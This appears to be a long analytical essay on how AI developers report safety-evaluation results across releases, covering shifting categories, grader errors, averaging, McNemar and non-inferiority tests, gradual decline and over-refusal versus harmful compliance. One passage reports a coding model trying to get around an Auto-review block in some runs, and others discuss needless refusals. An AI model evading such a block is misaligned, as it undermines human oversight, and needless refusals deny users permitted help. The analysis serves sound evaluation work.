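Categories change as well as scores, which makes it hard to track one category from card to card. In December 2025, OpenAI reported illicit behaviour in a single row, where GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.853 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.827. By March, it had split that row into violent and nonviolent categories.

Readers can sometimes check whether splitting a category explains a change in scores, because a combined score must lie between the scores of its parts. In March, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.962 on the violent part and 0.656 on the nonviolent part, which would average to its December score of 0.853 if about 64% of the test cases were violent. The same mix would give GPT-5.2 Instant about 0.92, but it scored 0.827 in December. That is lower than both of its March scores (0.965 and 0.832), so something besides the split had changed.

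In May, OpenAI also combined hate and harassment into one test to remove overlap between them. This is reasonable, but it can hide a difference between the two categories. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still reported them separately, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.927 on hate and 0.810 on harassment. After a merger, readers see a single score that depends on how many conversations come from each category.

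In the July card's merged row, GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking have exactly the scores they had in April for hate alone, even though each had done worse on harassment. Their scores are unchanged in all eight rows that the two cards share, whereas GPT-5.5's score changed in seven of the eight. OpenAI most likely carried the older models' scores over from the April card and tested only GPT-5.5 and the new models for the July card. If so, the table contains results from two versions of the measurement, and comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 is safer than comparing it with the three older models.

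OpenAI says that "gore" is a new name for the same evaluation it previously called "violence". The company wanted to distinguish graphic content from help with violent acts. The new name is clearer, because a low "violence" score could alarm readers who assume the model was helping someone plan an attack. But the scores of all three older Instant models changed between March and May, so keeping the test definition fixed did not guarantee that results would stay the same.

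Some rows disappear from one card and return in a later one. The December card had a row for sexual content involving minors, one of the most serious categories, but the March card, which introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, gave no separate figure for it. When the row returned in May, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.845, compared with 0.908 for GPT-5.2 Instant. A developer that drops a row should name it and give the reason. In April, OpenAI explained that it had removed two image tests, on illicit behaviour and attack planning, because its disallowed-content tests already measured those harms.

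Like OpenAI, Anthropic has reorganised its categories. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes from earlier cards. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged child grooming with the sexualisation of children. Adding a category can change the overall average even if the model behaves as before, so the earlier model needs a score on the new set too.

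A measure can also keep its name while its unit changes. By coincidence, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 on emotional reliance in both December and March. The December score was the share of acceptable final responses in fixed conversations. By March, OpenAI had moved the category to simulated conversations that develop in response to the model, and the score was the share of acceptable messages across the whole exchange.

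OpenAI's switch in September from not_unsafe to "safe completion rate", which also covers the model's actions, raises a similar problem. An agent that tells the user it cannot help with a fraud after sending the fraudulent email could pass a test of its words but fail the new one. The two measures may well agree for conversations without tools. OpenAI scored both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra under the new measure, so the comparison between them is sound. The July card also gives not_unsafe scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not publish both measures for the same responses, so readers can't tell how much the new definition by itself changes a score.

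OpenAI has retired other tests because its models had become too good at them. In December it filtered StrongReject, a set of known jailbreaks, to remove the examples that all its models handled safely. Such a filter lowers scores without any change in behaviour. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts and the developer removes 500 that every model passes, its score drops from 0.95 to 0.90. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with attacks that run over several turns. In September it dropped two tests that recent models had saturated. Both tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

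### A grader stricter than the policy

In the April card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and, in a footnote, attributed the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so the grader had in effect applied a stricter policy than the written one. Updating only the policy text in a two-by-two comparison would not remove this kind of error, which is another reason for people to check a sample of the verdicts.

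OpenAI left the original score in the table and explained it, which is better than silently replacing it. But it gave no corrected score, so readers can't see whether any real violations remained. It also didn't say whether it had checked the older models' results for the same error. If GPT-5.4 Thinking's failures also included translations, its score should rise too.

Developers naturally investigate the scores that look bad for the new model. If they correct only those, the remaining errors will tend to make the baseline look worse than it was. They can avoid this by applying every correction to all the models in the comparison and reporting the scores before and after correction.

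### Updating the test and keeping a frozen one

Developers have good reasons to keep changing tests. A test that every model passes cannot measure further progress, and old tests miss new dangers. Anthropic, for example, updated its multi-turn evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats and adversarial behaviour. Known tests can also leak into training. In December OpenAI acknowledged that its two prompt-injection tests came from the same data it had used to train the models, so they did not measure how well the models would resist new attacks. And a developer that has decided to allow gory fiction has little reason to train its next model against a grader that still marks it as a violation.

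A frozen test can also mislead if the developer built it from an earlier model's failures. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks that attacking models had written to defeat its previous models. On the set about severe biological risks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the time and Astra refused 98.2% of the time. OpenAI noted that low scores for the older models were to be expected, since the prompts were designed to beat them. Astra also did better against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, so some of the improvement is real, but the 88-point gap overstates it. A frozen set should therefore include ordinary conversations that the developer chose without knowing which model would fail.

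It is still useful to keep an old test next to the new one. A frozen set can show the total effect of many small changes, which a series of new tests can't. Even when models score 0.99 and the test can no longer show improvement, it can still show a large drop. On one of the prompt-injection tests that OpenAI later retired, GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 0.561 in the May card and its three successors had scored at least 0.990. Running the old test would show whether a future model had fallen back to 0.56.

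The frozen set is most useful after a loosening, when the updated test inherently tends to favour the new release. The developer should freeze the conversations, the policy text and the grader together, keep the conversations out of training, and give each combination a version number. It should then report the old and new models' results on both the frozen and the current test, labelling those under the old policy so that readers don't mistake newly permitted content for a failure to follow current rules. For the invented example, the entry could read "0.90 to 0.84 under the previous policy, 0.95 to 0.94 under the current one".

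OpenAI has done something close to this for its alignment tests, which check whether models stay within their instructions and limits. On 22 September 2026 it added results from slightly updated versions of five tests to the Astra card and kept the original results in the main text. One test concerns Auto-review, a second model that can block risky commands from a coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one. OpenAI did not explain the difference, which may include random variation between runs. But anyone comparing a later model with GPT-5.6 Sol can now see roughly how much the choice of test version matters.

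## Testing each harm category instead of the average

Even with a fixed test, the developer has to decide how to summarise the scores. In a single average for the whole release, a gain in one category can cancel a loss in another, though the two usually affect different people. For example, a model's new reluctance to help with fraud does not benefit a reader who is shown unwanted gore.

### An average that covers five lower scores

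On 3 March 2026 OpenAI summed up GPT-5.3 Instant's disallowed-content results by saying that it did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. These are the scores from that card, before the rescoring in May:

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change since GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 | +0.265 |
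| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 | +0.021 |
| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 | −0.019 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 | −0.036 |
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 | −0.064 |
| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 | −0.091 |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 | −0.108 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.905 | −0.004 |

GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant in five of the eight categories. A large gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour offset most of those losses. The mean of the other seven categories fell from 0.945 to 0.902.

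The unweighted mean also contradicts OpenAI's order, putting GPT-5.3 Instant slightly below GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI may have weighted the rows; raising the weight of nonviolent illicit behaviour from 12.5% to 14% is enough to put GPT-5.3 Instant ahead. It may instead have included three further tests from a separate table, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The means over all eleven rows are 0.899, 0.927 and 0.921, which matches the stated order. The card does not give the formula, so readers can't tell which average OpenAI meant.

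OpenAI reported regressions on sexual content and, compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, on self-harm. It described the drops for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour as having low statistical significance, and said the model was on par with or better than previous launches in the other categories. For hate, this is true compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, but the model scored 0.091 lower than GPT-5.1 Instant, a bigger drop than the one OpenAI called a regression for sexual content.

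An average can hide a loss within a category too. The same card covers HealthBench Consensus, the part of OpenAI's health test that uses criteria physicians agreed on. The overall score fell only from 95.8% to 95.3%, but the score for one aspect of emergency triage, judging when to ask for more information before referring someone to care, fell by 10.1 points. The model got better at asking for missing information in general (up 4.4 points) and at hedging when the answer is uncertain (up 4.0), but those gains don't help a user with chest pain who needs to go to hospital at once. OpenAI counted a change on these criteria as a major win or loss only if it exceeded two points. A developer could set a similar threshold for harm categories and list every change above it.

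Outside researchers have found similar patterns. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% across ten domains. The six best models all averaged above 83%, yet each responded safely in no more than half of the tests on privacy and impersonation. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude versions on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks with structured data often broke. The sample was too small to show how common such regressions are, but overall correctness scores would not have revealed them.

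### Weights and floors

An unweighted mean counts a gory paragraph as heavily as advice on a suicide method. A developer can correct for this by giving more weight to the categories where a failure does more harm, but sensible people will choose different weights, and the choice can decide which model scores higher. Someone who worries most about fraud and suicide might triple the weight of nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm, and GPT-5.3 Instant would then beat GPT-5.1 Instant by 0.045. Someone who worries most about attacks might instead triple the weight of violent illicit behaviour and extremism, and GPT-5.3 Instant would then lose by 0.012. A developer that uses weights should therefore publish them before running the tests and report each category's score as well. Clinical trials that merge several outcomes into one composite result have the same problem.

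Category weights also don't account for how bad each failure is. OpenAI's score counts a mild violation and an appalling one equally. *SHARP* (2026) argues that worst-case failures matter more than average behaviour, and offers an alternative for social harms. Three judge models rate the severity of the harm in each response, and the summary statistics emphasise the worst responses.

A simpler method is to set a floor and fail the release if any category scores below it, regardless of gains in the others. With a floor of 0.85 in the March table, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant would each have failed only on nonviolent illicit behaviour, and GPT-5.3 Instant only on graphic violence. The developer can then see which category to fix, but couldn't from an average alone.

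The floor should be higher for sexual content involving minors than for gore. The right floor also depends on how hard the test is, so the developer has to reset it whenever the test changes. A model that drops from 0.99 to 0.86 still passes the floor, so the developer also needs to limit how far each score may fall from the baseline. If the developer has deliberately loosened a policy, it can apply both limits to the scores under the new policy and report the scores under the old one alongside them.

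### McNemar's test

Every score comes from a limited sample of conversations, so some falls are due to chance. In its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said it used an exact paired McNemar test against the previous production model to identify falls that were not due to chance.

"Paired" means that both models answer the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts where the verdict changed, because those that both models pass or both fail don't show which model is safer. If the two models were equally safe, each changed prompt would be as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

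Suppose a new model answers 100 prompts, of which 12 newly fail and 6 newly pass. Its score has fallen by six points. Of the 18 changed prompts, 6 went the less common way, so the calculation adds up the chances of getting 0 to 6 heads in 18 tosses and doubles the result to cover both directions:

p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + … + C(18,6)] ÷ 2¹⁸ = 2 × 31,180 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.24

Here C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 18. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in four, so most analysts would not call the fall significant. If the developer triples the test to 300 prompts and finds 36 new failures and 18 new passes, the score again falls by six points, but p is now about 0.02 because a larger test makes a fall of the same size easier to distinguish from chance.

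The exact version of the test is also conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. The rate averaged 2.0%, well under the permitted 5%, and they advise against ever reporting the exact test. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the invented case, the mid-p value is 0.17 for 100 prompts and 0.014 for 300.

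The choice of test can matter near the usual 5% threshold. One of their medical examples has a p-value of 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p. In a safety comparison, a test that avoids false alarms but misses more real changes favours the developer, because the missed changes include regressions.

Whichever version a developer uses, it should publish the number of prompts that changed in each direction. In the example, 18% of the verdicts changed although the score moved by only six points. *RADE* (2026) proposes a similar figure for updates to AI systems, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering or abstaining. People should inspect the requests whose outcome type changed, though a high share is not in itself a failure.

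Some of these changes are noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), which covers updates whose developers declare in advance what will change, treats this self-disagreement as a limit on what an auditor can certify. Running the old model twice on the same prompts would show how often it disagrees with itself.

### What "comparable" meant in the May card

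OpenAI marked the drops in GPT-5.5 Instant's scores for gore (from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806) as statistically significant. It described the model as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to GPT-5.3 Instant in all other categories, including hate, where the score fell from 0.904 to 0.827, and extremism, where it fell from 1.000 to 0.943. The drop for hate was larger than the drop for sexual content that OpenAI marked as significant.

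The missing asterisk in the extremism row is weak evidence against a regression, because the test set was probably small. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the four Instant models' scores (1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943) fit a set of 53 prompts with zero, one, zero and three failures. The 0.925 that OpenAI reported for the main GPT-5.5 model in April fits four failures out of 53. If the set did have 53 prompts, GPT-5.3 Instant passed all of them and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The difference would have reached the 5% threshold only with six failures, a drop of 11 points, so the test could not have detected a moderate regression.

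A confidence interval shows how uncertain a score is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for small sets of pass-or-fail results. For three failures in 53 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for the score runs from about 0.85 to 0.98. A reader who sees this range is unlikely to conclude that the model is as safe on extremism as one that passed every prompt. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI printed 95% intervals beside its scores on a fixed set of jailbreaks. The same format would suit every harm category.

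"No significant difference" means only that chance could explain the data, but so could a real loss. Small tests are the most likely to produce this result, so a developer that relies on it has less reason to collect more prompts.

### Non-inferiority margins

Medical researchers have a better way to show that a new treatment is about as good as the old one. They decide in advance on a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, and start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least that much. The treatment passes only if the data rule out that assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies the same test to a new prediction model and the reference model it might replace.

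For a harm category, the new model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop is below the margin. With b new failures and c new passes among n prompts, the drop is (b − c) ÷ n, and its approximate standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

In the 100-prompt example, the standard error is 0.042, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.02 (a slight improvement) to 0.14. With a margin of 0.03, the developer can't claim to have kept the old level of safety, because the data are compatible with a loss of 14 points. The same result would have been "not significant" under McNemar's test.

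A drop can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. If 100 of 5,000 prompts newly fail and 50 newly pass, the interval for the drop runs from about half a point to one and a half points. The model has become slightly worse, but by less than the three-point margin, and the developer can report both facts.

The method needs many prompts. If two equally safe models get different verdicts on 18% of the prompts, the developer needs nearly 1,600 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that any drop is below 0.03. If the verdicts differ on 5%, about 440 are enough.

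*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces human labelling by having people label only the cases where the old and new models disagree, since the other cases can't contribute to the difference between them. In the updates that needed human checks, this took a median of 327 labels instead of 2,906. The guarantee covers tasks such as classification but not open-ended text that a judge grades. Chatbot developers can still use the idea by having people check the prompts where the automated grader's verdict changed, though they would miss errors the grader made on both models.

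The developer also has to justify the margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* reports that drug regulators use the narrower of two limits. The first typically preserves at least half of the old drug's effect, and the second is the smallest loss that matters to patients. GPT-5 Instant's emotional reliance score, for example, rose from 0.688 to 0.986 with the October 2025 update. Preserving half of that gain would have let the next model's score fall to 0.837, which seems far too lenient for a safety fix. The developer would have had to rely on the second limit, which requires a judgement about harm.

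A narrow margin needs a larger test, so developers may be tempted to choose a wide one. The same paper notes earlier reports of wide margins in published drug trials. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, used a margin of two points because its 2,000 test items were too few to test a smaller one, and it advised a smaller margin where mistakes are serious. For sexual content involving minors or help with suicide, the developer should choose the margin first and then collect enough prompts to test it.

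A passing result means little if the test can't detect failure. *Through the looking glass* explains that a clinical trial which can't tell an effective drug from an ineffective one may wrongly show non-inferiority. OpenAI's biology row may have this weakness, since all three models scored 1.000. Drug researchers can guard against it with a placebo group, when that is ethical. An AI developer can more easily include a model it knows to be worse, such as a version without safety training, and conclude that the test is too easy if that model also passes.

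### Many categories at once

A developer that tests eight categories at the 5% level has about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed, assuming the tests are independent. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence in each test. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625.

Corrections like this can change published conclusions. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on a general-knowledge test and corrected for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

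In a safety report, however, the correction makes regressions harder to find. The 300-prompt example had a p-value of 0.02, which is not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the six-point drop would be reported as "comparable". A developer could even hide regressions by adding rows in which it expects no change. It is better to apply the correction only to claims of improvement and to repeat any test that shows a regression with fresh conversations, so that a false alarm leads only to a second test.

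A claim that no category fell by more than its margin doesn't need this correction. The claim is wrong only if at least one category did fall that far, and with 95% intervals that category would wrongly pass its own test at most about 2.5% of the time. However, requiring every category to pass makes a safe model more likely to fail. If each of eight independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the chance that all eight pass is only 17%.

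OpenAI did not correct for multiple comparisons in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, and said so. Before the release, it estimated how often the new model would break its policies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content on average as GPT-5.5. Two categories changed significantly at OpenAI's 10% threshold. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental-health responses fell by roughly 40%. If OpenAI tested 11 categories, the number it tracked for GPT-5.4, chance alone would produce about one such result, so either change may be noise. Even so, readers learned about a possible rise in sexual content that they could not have seen from the average.

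Significance is also harder to judge when test items are related. The May card's emotional reliance score, based on individual messages in simulated conversations, fell from 0.995 to 0.963. Failing messages rose from 5 to 37 in every 1,000, but OpenAI reported that the change was not significant. Messages in the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so 30 failures from two conversations are weaker evidence than 30 from 30 conversations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to account for such clusters when comparing several models. OpenAI did not say whether it had accounted for them.

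### Slow decline over several releases

The May card's scores for sexual content involving minors fell with every release: 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant, 0.908 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.845 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.810 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Failures rose from 76 to 190 in every 1,000 responses. OpenAI tested only the change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant for significance, and that change has no asterisk. The biggest fall came with GPT-5.3 Instant, but the March card had no row for this category, so neither card reports a significance test for it.

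The number of prompts is again missing, but 116 would fit the scores of the two newest models, with 18 failures for the earlier one and 22 for the later. An increase of four failures can't be significant at the 5% level in an exact McNemar test, even if no prompt went from failing to passing (p = 0.125). GPT-5.1 Instant would have failed about 9 of the 116, and the rise from 9 to 22 is significant however the failures overlap (p ≤ 0.03). If the test had 116 prompts, comparing the newest model only with its predecessor would therefore have missed a decline that a comparison with GPT-5.1 Instant would have detected.

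Medical researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". Each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before it and still pass its own trial. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations of software updates in which bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate.

Balachandran limits the risk of false verdicts across an unlimited series of updates by giving each update a share of a single error budget. But an update can still correctly pass with a loss just below the margin, and such losses add up over successive updates.

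Setting a separate margin for the fixed older baseline closes this gap. A developer might allow a drop of 0.03 from the previous release and no more than 0.04 from the fixed baseline, however many releases have come since. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins for migraine drugs partly on the original trials against placebo.

The baseline for each category should be a model that did well in that category, because almost any model can match a weak one. In the May table, GPT-5.1 Instant has the best score of the four models for sexual content involving minors and the worst for nonviolent illicit behaviour, so one old model can't be the baseline for every category. Choosing the highest of several past scores favours lucky results, so the developer should retest the chosen model on new prompts before fixing the baseline. After deliberately loosening its policy in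 one category, the developer can set a new baseline for that category and keep the others unchanged.

### When live experiments disagree with the tests

GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on both of OpenAI's offline self-harm tests, with 0.895 versus 0.923 on the standard test and 0.911 versus 0.920 in simulated conversations. But when OpenAI tried the model on real users before the launch, it did not see more undesirable responses about self-harm. OpenAI promised to investigate the disparity. The May card repeats that promise word for word and includes no findings.

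One possible explanation is that hard test conversations are a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked this for OpenAI's Thinking models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They found 13 cases in which the live rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Results on the hard conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in only seven. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any test prompt, so the test couldn't show a change.

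They had more success with deployment simulation, in which the new model, before its release, writes the next response in recent real conversations. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases. The exception was sexual content in the move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Failures on the hard conversations fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, and the simulation also predicted a fall, but measurement after the release showed that the live rate had risen from 53 to 89 in every 100,000 responses.

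The other possible explanation is that the live experiment was too small to detect an increase. Williams and colleagues found about 5 disallowed self-harm responses per 100,000 from GPT-5.2 Thinking. On the standard offline test, GPT-5.3 Instant's failures had risen by 36%. If Instant models fail about as often in live use, an experiment would need roughly 2.8 million graded responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the 5% level. Even detecting a doubling would take about 470,000 responses per model. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases combined. OpenAI did not publish the size of its experiment, so its statement that it "did not observe an increase" could mean that nothing changed or that the experiment was too small to detect the change.

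Live comparisons also need both models to run at the same time, with users assigned at random. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI also updated system prompts and other settings. In a comparison of the weeks before and after a release, such variation could look like an effect of the new model.

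Live data show how often a failure happens, while offline tests on hard conversations show how the model behaves once a dangerous situation arises. For common failures, such as disallowed sexual text, a large live experiment should normally carry more weight. For rare and severe failures, a worse offline result should still be reported as a regression unless the live experiment was large enough to rule out a similar increase in failures. The developer can show whether it was by publishing the number of responses graded, the number of failures under each model and the smallest increase the experiment could reliably have detected.

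## Separating fewer needless refusals from more harmful answers

Training a model to refuse less can reduce needless refusals, but it can also produce more answers that the policy forbids.

In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as substantially better at giving safe responses without lecturing users. A less preachy model may answer more harmless requests, more harmful ones, or both. It may also refuse as often as before, but in a friendlier tone.

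### Why one refusal count is not enough

A model has no direct access to a user's intent, so it has to estimate a request's risk from the conversation. In a simplified picture, it refuses every request whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. If training raises the threshold, needless refusals fall and harmful answers rise. Both errors can fall together only if the model gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

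Suppose a developer tests its old model and two candidates for the new one on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts about violence. Each response is either a refusal or a full answer.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Candidate A | 40 | 900 | 940 |
| Candidate B | 90 | 850 | 940 |

The developer could truthfully announce 6% fewer refusals for either candidate. All of candidate A's extra answers go to harmless prompts, but 50 of candidate B's 60 extra answers go to harmful ones, raising the number of harmful answers from 100 to 150.

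To tell the two apart, a reader needs two rates, measured on separate sets of prompts:

over-refusal rate = allowed requests refused ÷ allowed requests tested

harmful compliance rate = forbidden requests answered ÷ forbidden requests tested

The developer should report the rates of needless refusals and harmful answers for each category, because a new release can refuse fewer requests about fiction and more about medicine. Anthropic's system cards pair the share of harmless responses to requests that break the company's policy with the share of acceptable requests that the model refuses.

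A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones without testing whether it does both. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company trained Grok on both kinds of request to improve the boundary between answering and refusing. But its refusal test consists only of requests that violate its policy, so the test can't detect over-refusal.

### Refusals that become needless when the policy changes

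The policy determines which prompts count as harmful, so loosening it can change both rates before anyone retrains the model. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful prompts above ask for gory fiction, and the developer decides to allow it. Those 50 prompts move to the harmless set. The old model refused 45 of them, which was correct at the time but is needless under the new policy. Its over-refusal rate therefore rises from 10% (100 of 1,000) to 13.8% (145 of 1,050).

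If the new model writes all 50 scenes and otherwise behaves like the old one, its over-refusal rate is 9.5%. The developer could then report that needless refusals fell from 13.8% to 9.5%, although the whole fall comes from the looser policy and the model is no better at recognising a harmless request.

The developer can avoid this by keeping the 50 prompts in a third set, for requests that the policy now treats differently. The entry could read: "The new model wrote all 50 gory scenes that the previous policy forbade; the old model wrote 5." The other two sets then show whether the model's judgement improved on requests that the policy treats the same as before.

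### The Gemini 2.5 Flash regressions

Google reports safety results as changes from an earlier model. The June 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares two versions of the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash and gives the differences in percentage points.

| Automated test | April preview | General release | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 | Lower |
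| Violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | Lower |
| Violations, image to text | +9.6 | +12.9 | Lower |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 | Higher |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 | Higher |

The regressions of 4.1 and 9.6 points are for the preview. The generally available version broke Google's policies more often on all three safety tests, and it also followed instructions better. Raising the model's threshold for refusing would produce this pattern.

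Google DeepMind linked the two results, explaining that it had worked on instruction following and that its new models were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". Reviewers also read the flagged responses and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives, where the automated grader was wrong, or "not egregious". Those judged "not egregious" mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work, such as historical fiction.

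False positives and mild violations are different findings, and Google didn't publish how many responses fell into each group. A false positive means the developer has to fix the grader, while a mild violation is still something the model did. False positives also inflate the old model's violation rate, so they explain a rise only if the grader made more of them on the new model's responses. That is plausible, since the grader has more chances to err when a model writes more borderline fiction. Google could have checked by having people regrade a sample of responses from both models.

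Evaluators outside the development team also tested the model with prompts withheld from its developers. They found its safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, including on child safety, but Google's card gives no figures.

It is also unclear whether Google meant to loosen its policy. The card's list of harmful content still includes hate speech and sexually explicit material, with no stated exception for fiction. If Google had decided that a historical novel may contain a bigot's speech, it had loosened the policy and should have said so in the policy text. Otherwise, the mild violations were a regression, even if many readers would think the new behaviour more sensible.

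### Reading the later Gemini tables

The Gemini 3 cards have a row for "unjustified refusals" where the 2.5 Flash card had one for instruction following. The series starts with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), continues with *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), and runs to *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) in August and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) in September.

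| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
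| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

The plus and minus signs are easy to misread. A minus is good in the three violation columns, and a plus is good for tone. The last column is ambiguous because Google named it after a fault, unjustified refusals, but describes it as measuring the model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe. In the earlier cards, the colour of each number was meant to show whether the change was an improvement, which doesn't help a reader who has only the text. In the 3.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind also described the colours inconsistently, as blue and orange above the table but green and yellow in a footnote.

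The August and September cards print "Lower is better" beside unjustified refusals, which settles the question. The older tables are consistent with that reading. Google called the rises of 3.7 and 0.8 points in that column "non-egregious", as it did small rises in violations, but didn't use the term for the fall of 10.4 points. So Gemini 3 Flash refused far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more.

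Google used nearly the same summary sentence for four of the six models (3 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), claiming that the new model outperforms the old one "across both safety and tone" while keeping unjustified refusals low.

The sentence fits Gemini 3 Flash best. Text and image violations fell, needless refusals fell a lot, and the multilingual result barely changed. We would expect this pattern from better judgement rather than a shifted threshold. The sentence also fits Gemini 3.5 Flash fairly well, although refusals rose slightly.

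The claim is only partly true for Gemini 3 Pro. Text violations fell by 10.4 points, but image violations rose by 3.1 and unjustified refusals by 3.7. On this measure, the model became less safe for customers who use it to describe photographs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the claim that it "outperforms" is based on changes of at most a third of a point, and two of the three safety scores got worse. Google DeepMind summarised those results better when it also described them as consistent with the Gemini 3 Pro assessment.

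The last two cards use the more cautious wording "performs similarly". For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind added that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". It deserves credit for putting the regression in the summary, but this 5.4-point rise in violations is the largest in the table. If it is slight, then so are most of the improvements, including the 3.9-point fall in text violations behind the claim that Gemini 3.5 Flash outperformed its predecessor.

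Nobody outside Google can check whether unjustified refusals are "low", because the tables show only changes, not levels. A rise of 3.7 points could take the rate from 1% to 4.7% or from 40% to 43.7%. The refusals column also isn't broken down by language or type of content, so readers can't match it to the violations. The extra refusals from Gemini 3.8 Flash may have come in English, or in the same languages as the extra violations, which would mean its judgement got worse in those languages.

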